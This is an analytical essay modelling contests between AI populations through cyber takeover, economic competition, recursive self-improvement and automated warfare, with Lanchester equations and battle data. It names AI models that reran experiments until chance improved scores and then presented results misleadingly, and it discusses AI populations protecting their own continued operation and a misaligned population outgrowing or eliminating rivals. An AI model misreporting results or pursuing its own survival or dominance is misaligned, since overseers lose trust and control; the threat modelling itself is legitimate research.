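Cyber conflict could more plausibly cross the extinction threshold than any of the others. Simple takeover already puts *m* near 1, and long chains of steps or nearly complete knowledge of each other's flaws could push it higher. The danger is greatest if both populations run similar software on connected machines and nobody restores the losses. The weaker side could then lose every machine its rival can reach, even if copies of it survived elsewhere.

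Withdrawal is also plausible. In a contest for machines that neither side yet holds, a much weaker side is no longer certain to compete once *m* is slightly above 1, and waiting takes few resources for an AI population that needs only to store its weights. In the shared-income model, the richer side gains ground only when *m* is above 3, which would require something like the eight-step race with no diminishing returns. There is less reason to expect cyber conflict alone to produce an *m* that high.

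Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives two populations of the same model unequal amounts of computing power on an isolated network and counts the machines each captures from a common pool. If a two-to-one advantage in computing power led to captures at two to one, *m* would be 1, and if it led to four to one, *m* would be 2. A second version could let the winners use the machines they captured, with and without people restoring machines to their former owners. It would also need to vary how much software the two populations share, since the botnet studies suggest this determines how much there is to capture.

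## Economic competition between AI systems

Two AI populations can also compete without attacking each other, for customers, investment, computing power and research results. Neither can seize what the other already has, so the weaker side disappears only if its income falls below the minimum it needs to survive. Competition for new customers can be very decisive. But a relative technical lead keeps growing only if greater capability speeds up further progress enough, and followers can offset that effect by copying.

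### Market share as a contest

Suppose each customer compares two AI services by their value per dollar, multiplied by a random factor for how well each service suits that customer. If this factor has the distribution used in Jia's derivation, market shares follow the ratio form. Nearly identical products suit each customer about equally well, so the random factor varies little and *m* is high.

If people check an aligned population's work before it reaches customers, and its rival can therefore offer 10% more value per dollar, the aligned population gets 45% of customers at *m* = 2, 28% at *m* = 10 and 13% at *m* = 20.

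A small lead takes effect quickly when customers can switch suppliers easily. Suppose switching is so difficult that only one in ten customers of two equally good suppliers switches in a year. By the earlier formula for draws, a small improvement by one supplier then moves only about 36% as many customers that year as it would if switching took no effort. If the improvement lasts, customers keep moving, so the difficulty of switching mainly gives the weaker supplier time to catch up.

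A prize for being first, such as a patent, turns a narrow lead into a total win. As in the search for software flaws, *m* is about 1 when one lucky discovery decides the race. It is higher, and resources matter more, when success takes many successive steps. If investors expect the leader to take most of the profits, a small technical lead can also attract most of the capital.

Near-identical products also make the prize smaller. If one firm can supply a service for $8 and its rival for $10, the cheaper firm can take every customer but cannot charge much more than $10. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar fear that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could become cheap substitutes and ruin the leading companies' margins. They think the best of these models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of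 more than $65 billion a year.

So far the market has not behaved like a contest with very high *m*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a standard index and cost 60% as much. Yet the closed companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year. Customers may value the last few points highly, or they may be slow to switch.

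### What keeps weaker firms alive

A specialist can survive by serving customers whom the leader serves badly or not at all. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The leader's larger budget matters little in such a niche unless its general model becomes good enough at the same task.

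Large buyers have their own reason to keep a weaker supplier in business. In the example with costs of $8 and $10, suppose the leader could charge $15 if its rival closed. A buyer of 100 units could buy 20 of them from the rival at $11, which costs about $20 more than buying everything from the leader at $10. If the rival closed, that buyer would pay $500 more for the same 100 units. But each buyer would prefer that others pay to keep the rival open, so it may close even though the buyers as a group would save money by supporting it.

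Government rules can protect weaker firms or drive them out of the market. A government could reserve part of its purchases for a second supplier. It could also close off a part of the market where weaker firms can survive, such as open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open models in 2026 but decided against it.

Some proposed rules would restrain the leader directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The first company to reach a limit would have to wait, which would let others catch up. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does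 not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A leader could therefore keep improving its models while staying within a limit based on loss alone.

### The growth threshold

A market leader can spend its income on research, and better AI can speed up that research. A simple model of this feedback makes the growth of capability, *A*, proportional to capability raised to a power *b*:

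$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A^b$$

If two sides follow the same law, the logarithm of the ratio between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_1}{A_2} = g\left(A_1^{\,b-1} - A_2^{\,b-1}\right)$$

When *b* is above 1, the right-hand side is positive for the leader, so the ratio between the leader and the weaker side grows. The ratio stays constant when *b* = 1 and shrinks when *b* is below 1. The table starts with a lead of 1.2 to 1, with the weaker side at *A* = 1 and *g* = 1.

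| Time | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 60 |

At *b* = 1.5, the formula gives the leader infinite capability at time 1.83, so the formula must stop being accurate before then. It still shows how a modest lead can suddenly become enormous.

The weaker side also keeps growing. At *b* = 1.5, it has 16 times its original capability by time 1.5, and it reaches each level about 0.17 time units after the leader. In this model, the delay stays constant over time for any value of *b*, so a steady lag in months cannot show whether *b* is above 1. The same delay means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

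What determines *b*? Suppose research input *R* produces progress according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *λ* describes how much extra input speeds up research and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research and *R* grows in proportion to *A*, then *b* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 when *λ*/*β* does. Under steady growth, *λ*/*β* is also the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research input, so past data can help estimate it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses ratios of this kind to ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. It also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated their work.

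The same research process can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether computing power grows with capability. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles *R* but doubling one raises it by only 41%. Take *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.75. If AI labour grows with capability while computing power stays fixed, *b* is 0.75 and a lead shrinks. If both grow with capability, *b* is 1.25 and the lead widens. A company that can use revenue from better models to buy more chips could therefore outgrow its rivals even if its software alone could not sustain the acceleration.

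### Evidence on research feedback

The most direct evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.

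METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Taken at face value, this puts *b* above 1. In the growth law, the proportional growth rate is *gA*ᵇ⁻¹. If that rate doubled while capability rose tenfold, *b* would be about 1.3, and if capability rose a hundredfold, about 1.15. Both figures are based on the assumption that rising capability caused the whole speed-up, but growth in money, staff or computing power also contributes to progress. The speed-up could also be a one-time increase, as when researchers adopt a useful tool, rather than a continuing acceleration.

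Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Because training compute also contributes to capability, algorithmic discovery must have become two to three times as fast. Discovery also needs computing power for experiments, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as effective. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has become about ten times as effective, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

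By the same arithmetic, a lead in AI labour may produce a much smaller lead in progress. Making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the overall pace, and a rival with more computing power can make up part of the difference. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up researchers further.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each further gain takes exponentially more resources. He also relied on the absence of visible acceleration, but that argument has weakened since he wrote in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could argue from public models alone that progress had not sped up much, but that METR's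 data on unreleased models make this hard to maintain. Naam's argument about diminishing returns still stands, because acceleration while resources are growing does not show that the loop would continue without that growth.

AI's contribution to research is also uneven. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. After adjusting for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then presented the results misleadingly.

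Two newer models failed to match the human method even though they already had information about it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. This is consistent with METR's finding, because AI can greatly speed up coding and experiments under human direction before it can run a whole research project. But people then remain part of the feedback loop, and the growth law with *R* proportional to *A* assumes that they are not.

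### How quickly followers catch up

The growth law assumes that each side learns only from its own work. Suppose instead that copying adds *δ* times the logarithm of the capability ratio to the follower's growth rate. For a small lead, the ratio then widens only if

$$b > 1 + \frac{\delta}{\text{current growth rate}}$$

This resembles the extinction threshold with an equal outside supply, with copying taking the place of new resources. Unlike in that case, growth keeps accelerating if *b* is above 1, so a fixed rate of copying eventually becomes too slow to stop the lead from widening. With *b* = 1.5 and *δ* = 1, the lead in the earlier table first shrinks from 1.2 to about 1.15. It starts to widen again once capability has roughly quadrupled, and reaches about 1.23 at time 1.5, compared with 2.4 without copying.

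In practice, followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a public proprietary model had first reached each new open model's score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

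The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer.

The capability gap between open and closed models can widen even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. At the time, that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the closed models' pace doubled and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. However, Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

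How far advances spread depends partly on whether they come from algorithms or computing power. Kaplan writes that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rival can copy an algorithm much more easily than a data centre. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

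Copying an algorithm may help a smaller rival less than it helped the inventor, because some methods work better in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. If many advances are like this, a follower needs the leader's scale as well as its knowledge to benefit as much. Davidson himself is concerned that such methods make software progress look more independent of computing power than it is, though he thinks this probably has only a small effect on the case for a software intelligence explosion.

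### Outgrowing everyone else

Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation of the METR findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If *b* is well above 1 and the leading project keeps its discoveries secret, it could then become more capable than all its rivals combined without attacking any of them. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects real self-improvement but no such rapid takeoff. Lambert still foresees an oligopoly of two or perhaps three companies that have the best models and the resources to build their successors, so the field could narrow even if no project crosses the growth threshold.

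The same reasoning applies to countries, where the leader's chance of pulling ahead depends heavily on whether the others work together. Suppose one country has a capability of 1 and six others have 0.5 each, so the leader has 25% of the total. At *b* = 1.5 and *g* = 1, if each country develops separately, the leader has 54% of the total by time 1.5 and 82% by time 1.8. If the six combine their efforts from the start and grow as a single unit of 3, they outgrow the leader, whose share falls to about 2% by time 1.

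A misaligned population could benefit from divisions among aligned populations. Companies that refuse to share research with each other might all fall behind a rival smaller than all of them combined. Sharing everything would remove that disadvantage but make it easier for the rival to copy them.

There is currently limited evidence that one country will soon outgrow the rest. On 3 December, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American proprietary leader by Raschka's measure, and about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. A three-month gap would matter much more if several years' worth of progress happened in that time.

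### Falling behind and going under

A company's revenue can grow quickly even as it loses much of its market share. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew 3.5-fold a year while the other grew tenfold, the slower one's share would fall from 50% to 26% in a year, though its revenue would have more than tripled. Anthropic's rise also shows that an early lead in customers may not last.

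But the viability minimum can rise too. A company that must train a leading model every few months may fail with an income that would have been ample a year earlier. If it stops trying to build leading models and sells cheaper or more specialised services, its minimum falls and it may survive with a small market share.

If an AI population rents its hardware, a stronger rival's success can directly raise the minimum income it needs to keep running. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour running the better model and $2 an hour running the weaker one. If demand for the better model is large enough, chip owners can charge almost $3 an hour. The weaker population can then no longer pay its rent, even though its work is worth as much as before. If it owned its chips, it could keep running, although it would earn more by leasing them to its rival. Owning hardware would therefore protect a population that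 valued its own continued operation, but not one whose owners wanted only the highest profit.

Trade protects a weaker AI population less than it protects a less capable person. A person who is worse at everything can still find work, because more capable people have only so many hours. An AI population's main resource is computing power, which its rival can use directly. The weaker population is therefore worth employing only if it can do something with that computing power that the stronger one cannot do better.

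Complementarity gives a stronger reason for restraint. A population that designs chips has reason not to bankrupt the only one that can run the factories, but it also has reason to learn to run them itself. Suppose it pays its partner $3 billion a year more than it would spend doing the work itself, and building a replacement would cost $12 billion. The replacement would pay for itself in four years. If AI progress halves the cost of building it every year, a replacement built two years later would pay for itself in one. Mutual dependence may therefore protect the weaker side only while it is expensive to replace, and both sides can see that period coming to an end.

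## Automated armed conflict

Armed force can destroy computers and the power stations and factories that supply them, whereas a company that loses its customers still owns its computers. In the best-known equations of combat, the stronger army always wins, which is as decisive as a contest can be. Estimates of decisiveness (*m*) from real battles are much lower, ranging from below 1 to about 5. Automation could raise or lower *m*, depending mainly on whether forces can find each other and replace their losses.

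### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester's equations of 1916 describe how two armies wear each other down. Suppose every unit can see the enemy and aim at it. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

*A* and *B* are the numbers of surviving units, and *α* and *β* are the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the square law, which states that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If forces of 1.2 and 1 have equal quality (*α* = *β*), *A*² − *B*² stays at 1.44 − 1 = 0.44, so the larger force still has √0.44, or about 0.66, when the smaller one reaches zero.

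Under this law, a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. An army half the size of its opponent therefore needs units four times as effective to match it.

If units cannot see their targets and fire into an area, they hit less often as the enemy thins out. Losses then depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha AB$$

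Now *αA* − *βB* stays constant, which is called the linear law. The winner of the same battle keeps only 0.2. The loser is again wiped out, although under blind fire its last few units take longer and longer to hit. A series of one-on-one duels also follows the linear law, because the larger army's extra fighters have to wait their turn.

The exponent in Lanchester's square law describes how numbers trade off against quality. It is easy to confuse with *m* = 2, but it has nothing to do with chance. When two armies are equal in quality, the larger one is certain to win under both the linear and square laws, however small its lead. Hirshleifer therefore equated Lanchester's model with an infinite *m*.

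Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, warns that this reading can mislead. Lanchester's equations approximate a random process well only when armies are large and not closely matched. The error is easy to calculate if chance decides which side loses the next unit.

| Forces | Larger side wins, one-on-one duels | Larger side wins, aimed fire |
|---|---|---|
| 12 against 10 | 67% | 77% |
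| 120 against 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1,200 against 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

For duels, *m* is about 4 in the first row and about 13 in the second. Outcomes between larger armies come closer to the certainty of Lanchester's model, for the same reason that the majority result of many independent engagements is more predictable than the result of a single one.

### A force that hides

Guerrillas can often see an army that cannot see them. Deitchman's 1962 paper *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* combines the two laws to describe this. The hidden force, *H*, uses aimed fire, while the regular force, *R*, can only fire into the area where it thinks the guerrillas are:

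$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -hH, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = -rRH$$

The hidden force wins if 2*hH* is greater than *rR*² at the start. Suppose 20 hidden units face 200 visible ones, and each visible unit, firing blindly, initially destroys targets at 1% of a hidden unit's rate. The hidden force wins and keeps half its units. If the visible units could aim as well as the hidden ones, they would win and lose about one unit.

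The regular force would need more than 283 units, or 14 for every guerrilla, to win without better aim. Deitchman concluded that regular armies would find it extremely difficult to manage with much lower ratios than they had needed in successful campaigns.

Concealment mainly biases the conflict in favour of the hidden side. It also gives a beaten side something close to a refuge, because its remaining units become harder to hit as their number falls.

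### Estimates from battles

Hwang estimated *m* from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, measuring effort by the number of soldiers on each side. In the ratio form, *m* is how strongly the logarithm of the force ratio affects the odds of winning. He estimated this effect while allowing for differences between armies and between wars. A coin toss determined whether each battle entered the data from the winner's side or the loser's.

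Hwang's estimate was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.94. At 0.70, an army twice the size of its opponent would win 62% of the time. When Hwang instead entered every battle from both sides, the estimate rose to 0.80 and the upper end of the interval rose to just above 1.

Hwang's estimate for the Second World War was 3.42, which gives a side with a two-to-one advantage a 91% chance of winning. This data set measures strength differently from the first, using Trevor Dupuy's ratios of "combat power", which adjust numbers for weapons, terrain and the quality of the troops. The higher estimate therefore does not show that war had become five times as decisive. Dupuy held that the winner always had greater combat power, even when it was the smaller force. If analysts judge troop quality partly by results, combat power will predict results well whatever the true value of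 *m*.

The data set also seems to count each engagement twice. Its lowest ratio, 0.1326, is the inverse of its highest, 7.54, and its median is exactly 1. If it does double-count, the estimate is less precise than it looks, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.3.

The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, publishes simpler figures on how often attackers won at different force ratios. In a 2019 article on engagements between 1904 and 1991, it reports a very clear relationship between force ratios and victory across 672 cases. In the European theatre in 1944, attackers with no real advantage in numbers failed in all five cases. Attackers failed 21% of the time at ratios of 1.15 to 1.88, 10% at 1.95 to 2.56, and in none of the 42 cases at 2.71 or above.

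Placing each engagement at the middle of its band and fitting the ratio form gives an *m* of about 5. The same method gives about 2.5 for American attacks on German forces in Italy in 1943–44. Those attackers won 43% of the time at ratios of 1.5 to 1.95 and 71% of the time at ratios of 2.58 to 2.96. Both estimates of *m* are rough, and the interval for Italy runs from below 1 to almost 5.

| Evidence | *m* | Extinction threshold with capture feedback (1) | Withdrawal threshold (between 1 and 2) | Richer side gains ground in the shared-income model (3) |
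|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century battles, by headcount | 0.70 | below | below | below |
| Italy, 1943–44 | about 2.5 | probably above | probably above | unclear |
| European theatre, 1944 | about 5 | above | above | probably above |
| Second World War, by combat power | 3.42 | above | probably above | unclear |

These values of *m* are for single battles, and a war can be more decisive than its battles. If the side that won most of the battles took everything, three independent battles at *m* = 0.70 would raise the war's effective *m* above the extinction threshold, and 29 would raise it above 3. If each battle only moved the front a little, 0.70 would still apply.

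### Commanders choose their battles

A general who is badly outnumbered usually avoids battle unless he has some other advantage. The outnumbered armies in the records are therefore stronger than one would expect from their numbers. In the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), attackers with less than half the defender's numbers won 54% of 13 battles. In the Second World War, when many attacks were part of larger operations, attackers outnumbered by that much won 22% of the time.

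This kind of selection can hide most of the effect of army size. Suppose *m* is 2, but an army with half its opponent's numbers attacks only when surprise makes each of its soldiers three times as effective. It wins 69% of its attacks, while an army with twice its opponent's numbers and no surprise wins 80%. A researcher who knew only the headcounts would estimate *m* at about 0.4.

In the Arab–Israeli wars, superior numbers do not seem to have helped attackers. The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) shows that outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 engagements, while attackers with three to six times the defender's strength won only three of 11. This is probably because the smaller army was usually the better one. Hwang cites Stephen Biddle's argument that tactics can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

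Jia and colleagues describe two further problems. Troop numbers leave out morale, intelligence and logistics, and this kind of measurement error tends to make estimates of *m* too low. Commanders also respond to events, for example by sending reserves to a collapsing front, so the course of a battle also affects effort. Researchers can reduce both problems by using a variable that affects the outcome only through effort, as studies of civil war have done with rainfall.

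*How does size matter for military success* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) avoided the measurement problem by studying 19,229 battles in an online game whose developer could supply exact figures for what each side committed. The best-fitting formula divides the difference between the two forces by their total, and it can give even an unarmed side some chance of winning. But players lose much less than soldiers do, and they too choose which battles to fight.

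Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial despite changes in technology. Leadership, morale and surprise also remained important. All three vary between battles, and automation would alter each of them.

### Machines that do not run away

In Lanchester's model, armies fight until one is gone, but human armies usually retreat or surrender much earlier. In the battle of 1.2 against 1 under aimed fire, suppose the smaller side retreats after losing a fifth of its force. The larger side then has 1.04 left and the smaller side 0.8. The ratio has grown only from 1.2 to 1.3, and the loser can fight again.

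Machines that never panic could lose everything in a single battle. They would also leave the winner weaker, with 0.66 instead of 1.04, so a third party might then be able to defeat it. But an AI commander could withdraw its machines in good order once further losses stopped being worthwhile, which frightened soldiers rarely manage.

Morale also makes outcomes depend more on chance. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* represents the discipline and morale of troops by letting their effectiveness change during the fight. If machines perform equally well from start to finish, chance matters less and *m* rises. Differences in skill might shrink too, because two AI populations that had studied the same wars and could run the same simulations would probably differ less in tactics than the armies in the Arab–Israeli wars did. The side with more machines would then win more reliably.

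### Cheap units and shared sensing

Replacing a few expensive weapons with many cheap ones makes a battle more predictable, as the table comparing 12 against 10 with 120 against 100 shows. Under the square law, a side that buys units at a quarter of the price, and so gets four times as many, has a stronger force if each cheap unit is more than a sixteenth as effective as an expensive one. If both sides switch, neither gains an advantage, but the side with more resources becomes more certain to win.

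The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on cheap units, although people still controlled most of the drones. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones were responsible for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. It also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 30% get through and their failures are independent, at least one of ten drones sent at a target will reach it 97% of the time.

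Such numbers are useful only against targets a side can find. In the earlier example, 200 visible units lost to 20 hidden ones because their blind fire became less effective as the hidden force shrank. If shared sensors instead let each of the 200 fire at a steady 2% of a hidden unit's effectiveness, the visible side would win with 141 units left. Even poor information can decide the outcome if it does not get worse as the enemy's numbers fall.

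When both sides have working sensors, however, an army that gathers its forces to use the square law also gives the enemy a large, visible target. Both armies therefore spread out, and the battle breaks up into small engagements in which neither can concentrate its fire.

### Jamming and dispersal

Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. It is a shared cause of failure because it can disable a whole fleet at once. Suppose a side with 120 drones would beat one with 100 in 99% of battles, but each side has a 20% chance of having its entire fleet jammed. A side loses if only its fleet is jammed. The larger side's chance of winning falls to 83%, and building more drones of the same kind cannot raise it much above that.

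Both armies in Ukraine responded to radio jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Drones that find their own targets would not need a link to an operator, but if they all ran the same software, they would still share any weakness in it. A population that relied on its greater numbers would therefore have reason to run several different systems.

The weaker side can protect itself more directly by dispersing. If it spreads its machines over many places and each side keeps the places it wins, no single victory decides the whole conflict. The stronger side also has to search everywhere for those machines. But a large AI model needs steady electricity and chips that exchange data quickly, so an AI population can disperse its drones far more easily than its computing power.

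### Interceptors and their targets

Defenders often spend much more on stopping a weapon than the attacker spent on building it. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while Russia's long-range attack drones are commonly estimated to cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each. At $35,000 per drone, the interceptor costs more than 100 times as much as the drone it destroys. Firing it may still be right if the drone would otherwise destroy a power station.

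Cheaper interceptors can reverse this. By 2025, Ukraine was using small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If stopping a $35,000 drone takes two $3,000 interceptors, the defender spends about 17% as much as the attacker. In a contest model, this cost ratio is a bias in the defender's favor.

Decisiveness also depends on how many weapons a side can stop. Suppose 12 units face 10, every unit fires four missiles at once, and each unit can stop a certain number of incoming missiles.

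| Missiles each unit can stop | Hits by the larger side | Hits by the smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 40 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Without defences, a 20% lead in numbers produces 20% more hits. As defences improve, the larger side lands a growing share of the hits, until it is the only one landing any. With slightly better defences, neither side can land any. Better defences can therefore make a conflict extremely decisive, and a small further improvement can turn it into a deadlock.

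Real defences fail more gradually than this. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine, whose air force reported stopping 747 of them. About one in 12 got through, enough to do damage but far too few to end the war.

### Factories and power supply

In Lanchester's model, neither army receives new weapons. If both sides instead build replacements at the same rate, the outcome depends on whether they can aim. Suppose each side adds one unit per period and the forces again start at 1.2 and 1, with *α* and *β* equal to 1. Under aimed fire, the larger force destroys more than the smaller one does, so the gap keeps growing and the smaller force disappears after about 2.3 periods. Under blind fire, both sides always lose the same number of units, so the gap stays at 0.2 and the forces settle at about 1.1 and 0.9.

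Two dispersed armies with secure factories can therefore fight indefinitely. Attacks on factories end this balance. If one side's production falls below the other's, the gap grows every period even under blind fire, until the side that builds less has almost nothing left.

Attacks on a chip supplier can also lower the extinction threshold when neither population controls the supplier and both get equal numbers of chips from it. The threshold was 2 with 10% of computing power contested and 10% replaced per round. It falls to 1.2 if the attacks cut replacement to 2%.

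Capturing a factory or data centre increases an attacker's lead more than destroying it, because the attacker can use what it captures in the next round. If a side with 60 units of computing power destroys 10 of its rival's 40, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 2. Capturing those 10 units raises it to 2.3. A population has a reason to limit the damage if it wants its rival's chips, but not if it only wants to eliminate the rival.

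A weaker side can sometimes do great damage to valuable, concentrated targets. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Many of the aircraft hit were long-range bombers that Russia can no longer build. The attack took 18 months to prepare and depended on surprise, so it is weak evidence about what an equally small force could do against a defender who expected it. Data centres and power stations are at least as hard to hide as bombers, whichever AI population depends on them.

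### What a stalemate implies

Russia has several times Ukraine's population and a much larger economy, but in 2025 it captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory, according to estimates based on Institute for the Study of War maps. If the war were highly decisive, this advantage should have grown quickly. In the capture model at *m* = 1.5, for example, a lead of 2 to 1 becomes more than 10 to 1 after three rounds.

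A strong defence could produce the same stalemate at a high *m*, but only by coincidence. At *m* = 4, the defender would need a 16-to-1 defensive advantage to have even odds against an attacker with twice its resources. If the attacker's resources then grew to three times the defender's, the attacker's odds would rise to about 5 to 1. At *m* = 1, a 2-to-1 defensive advantage would be enough for even odds, and the same growth in resources would raise the attacker's odds to only 1.5 to 1. A front is therefore more likely to hardly move while aid, recruitment and weapons production keep changing when *m* is low.

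Foreign aid weakens the inference, because it made the two sides' resources less unequal than their economies. The stalemate might also reflect small stakes. If two nearly equal sides fight over only 1% of their resources per round, the gap between them grows by 3% a round at *m* = 4. An observer could easily miss such slow growth, even though it would eventually eliminate one side. The stalemate is evidence that a modest lead does not bring quick victory, but it does not prove that *m* is below 1.

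The deadlock also arose under particular conditions. Each side could detect and punish an enemy that massed its forces, but could not find all the forces that had dispersed. Both kept producing or receiving weapons, and people had to operate the drones and hold the ground. One side could break such a deadlock if it alone learned to find dispersed forces, since it could then aim its fire while its rival still fired blindly. It could also do so by crippling its rival's factories, or by building defences that stopped almost all enemy attacks while its own still got through.

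If both sides gained the same abilities at the same time, the war might become more intense. The side with more resources would gain most from changes that let both armies aim their fire, because the square law magnifies its lead. In a war between AI populations, robots could also repair captured factories and restart them within weeks. Victories would then add to the winner's strength much faster than they have in Ukraine, where captured towns are mostly ruins.
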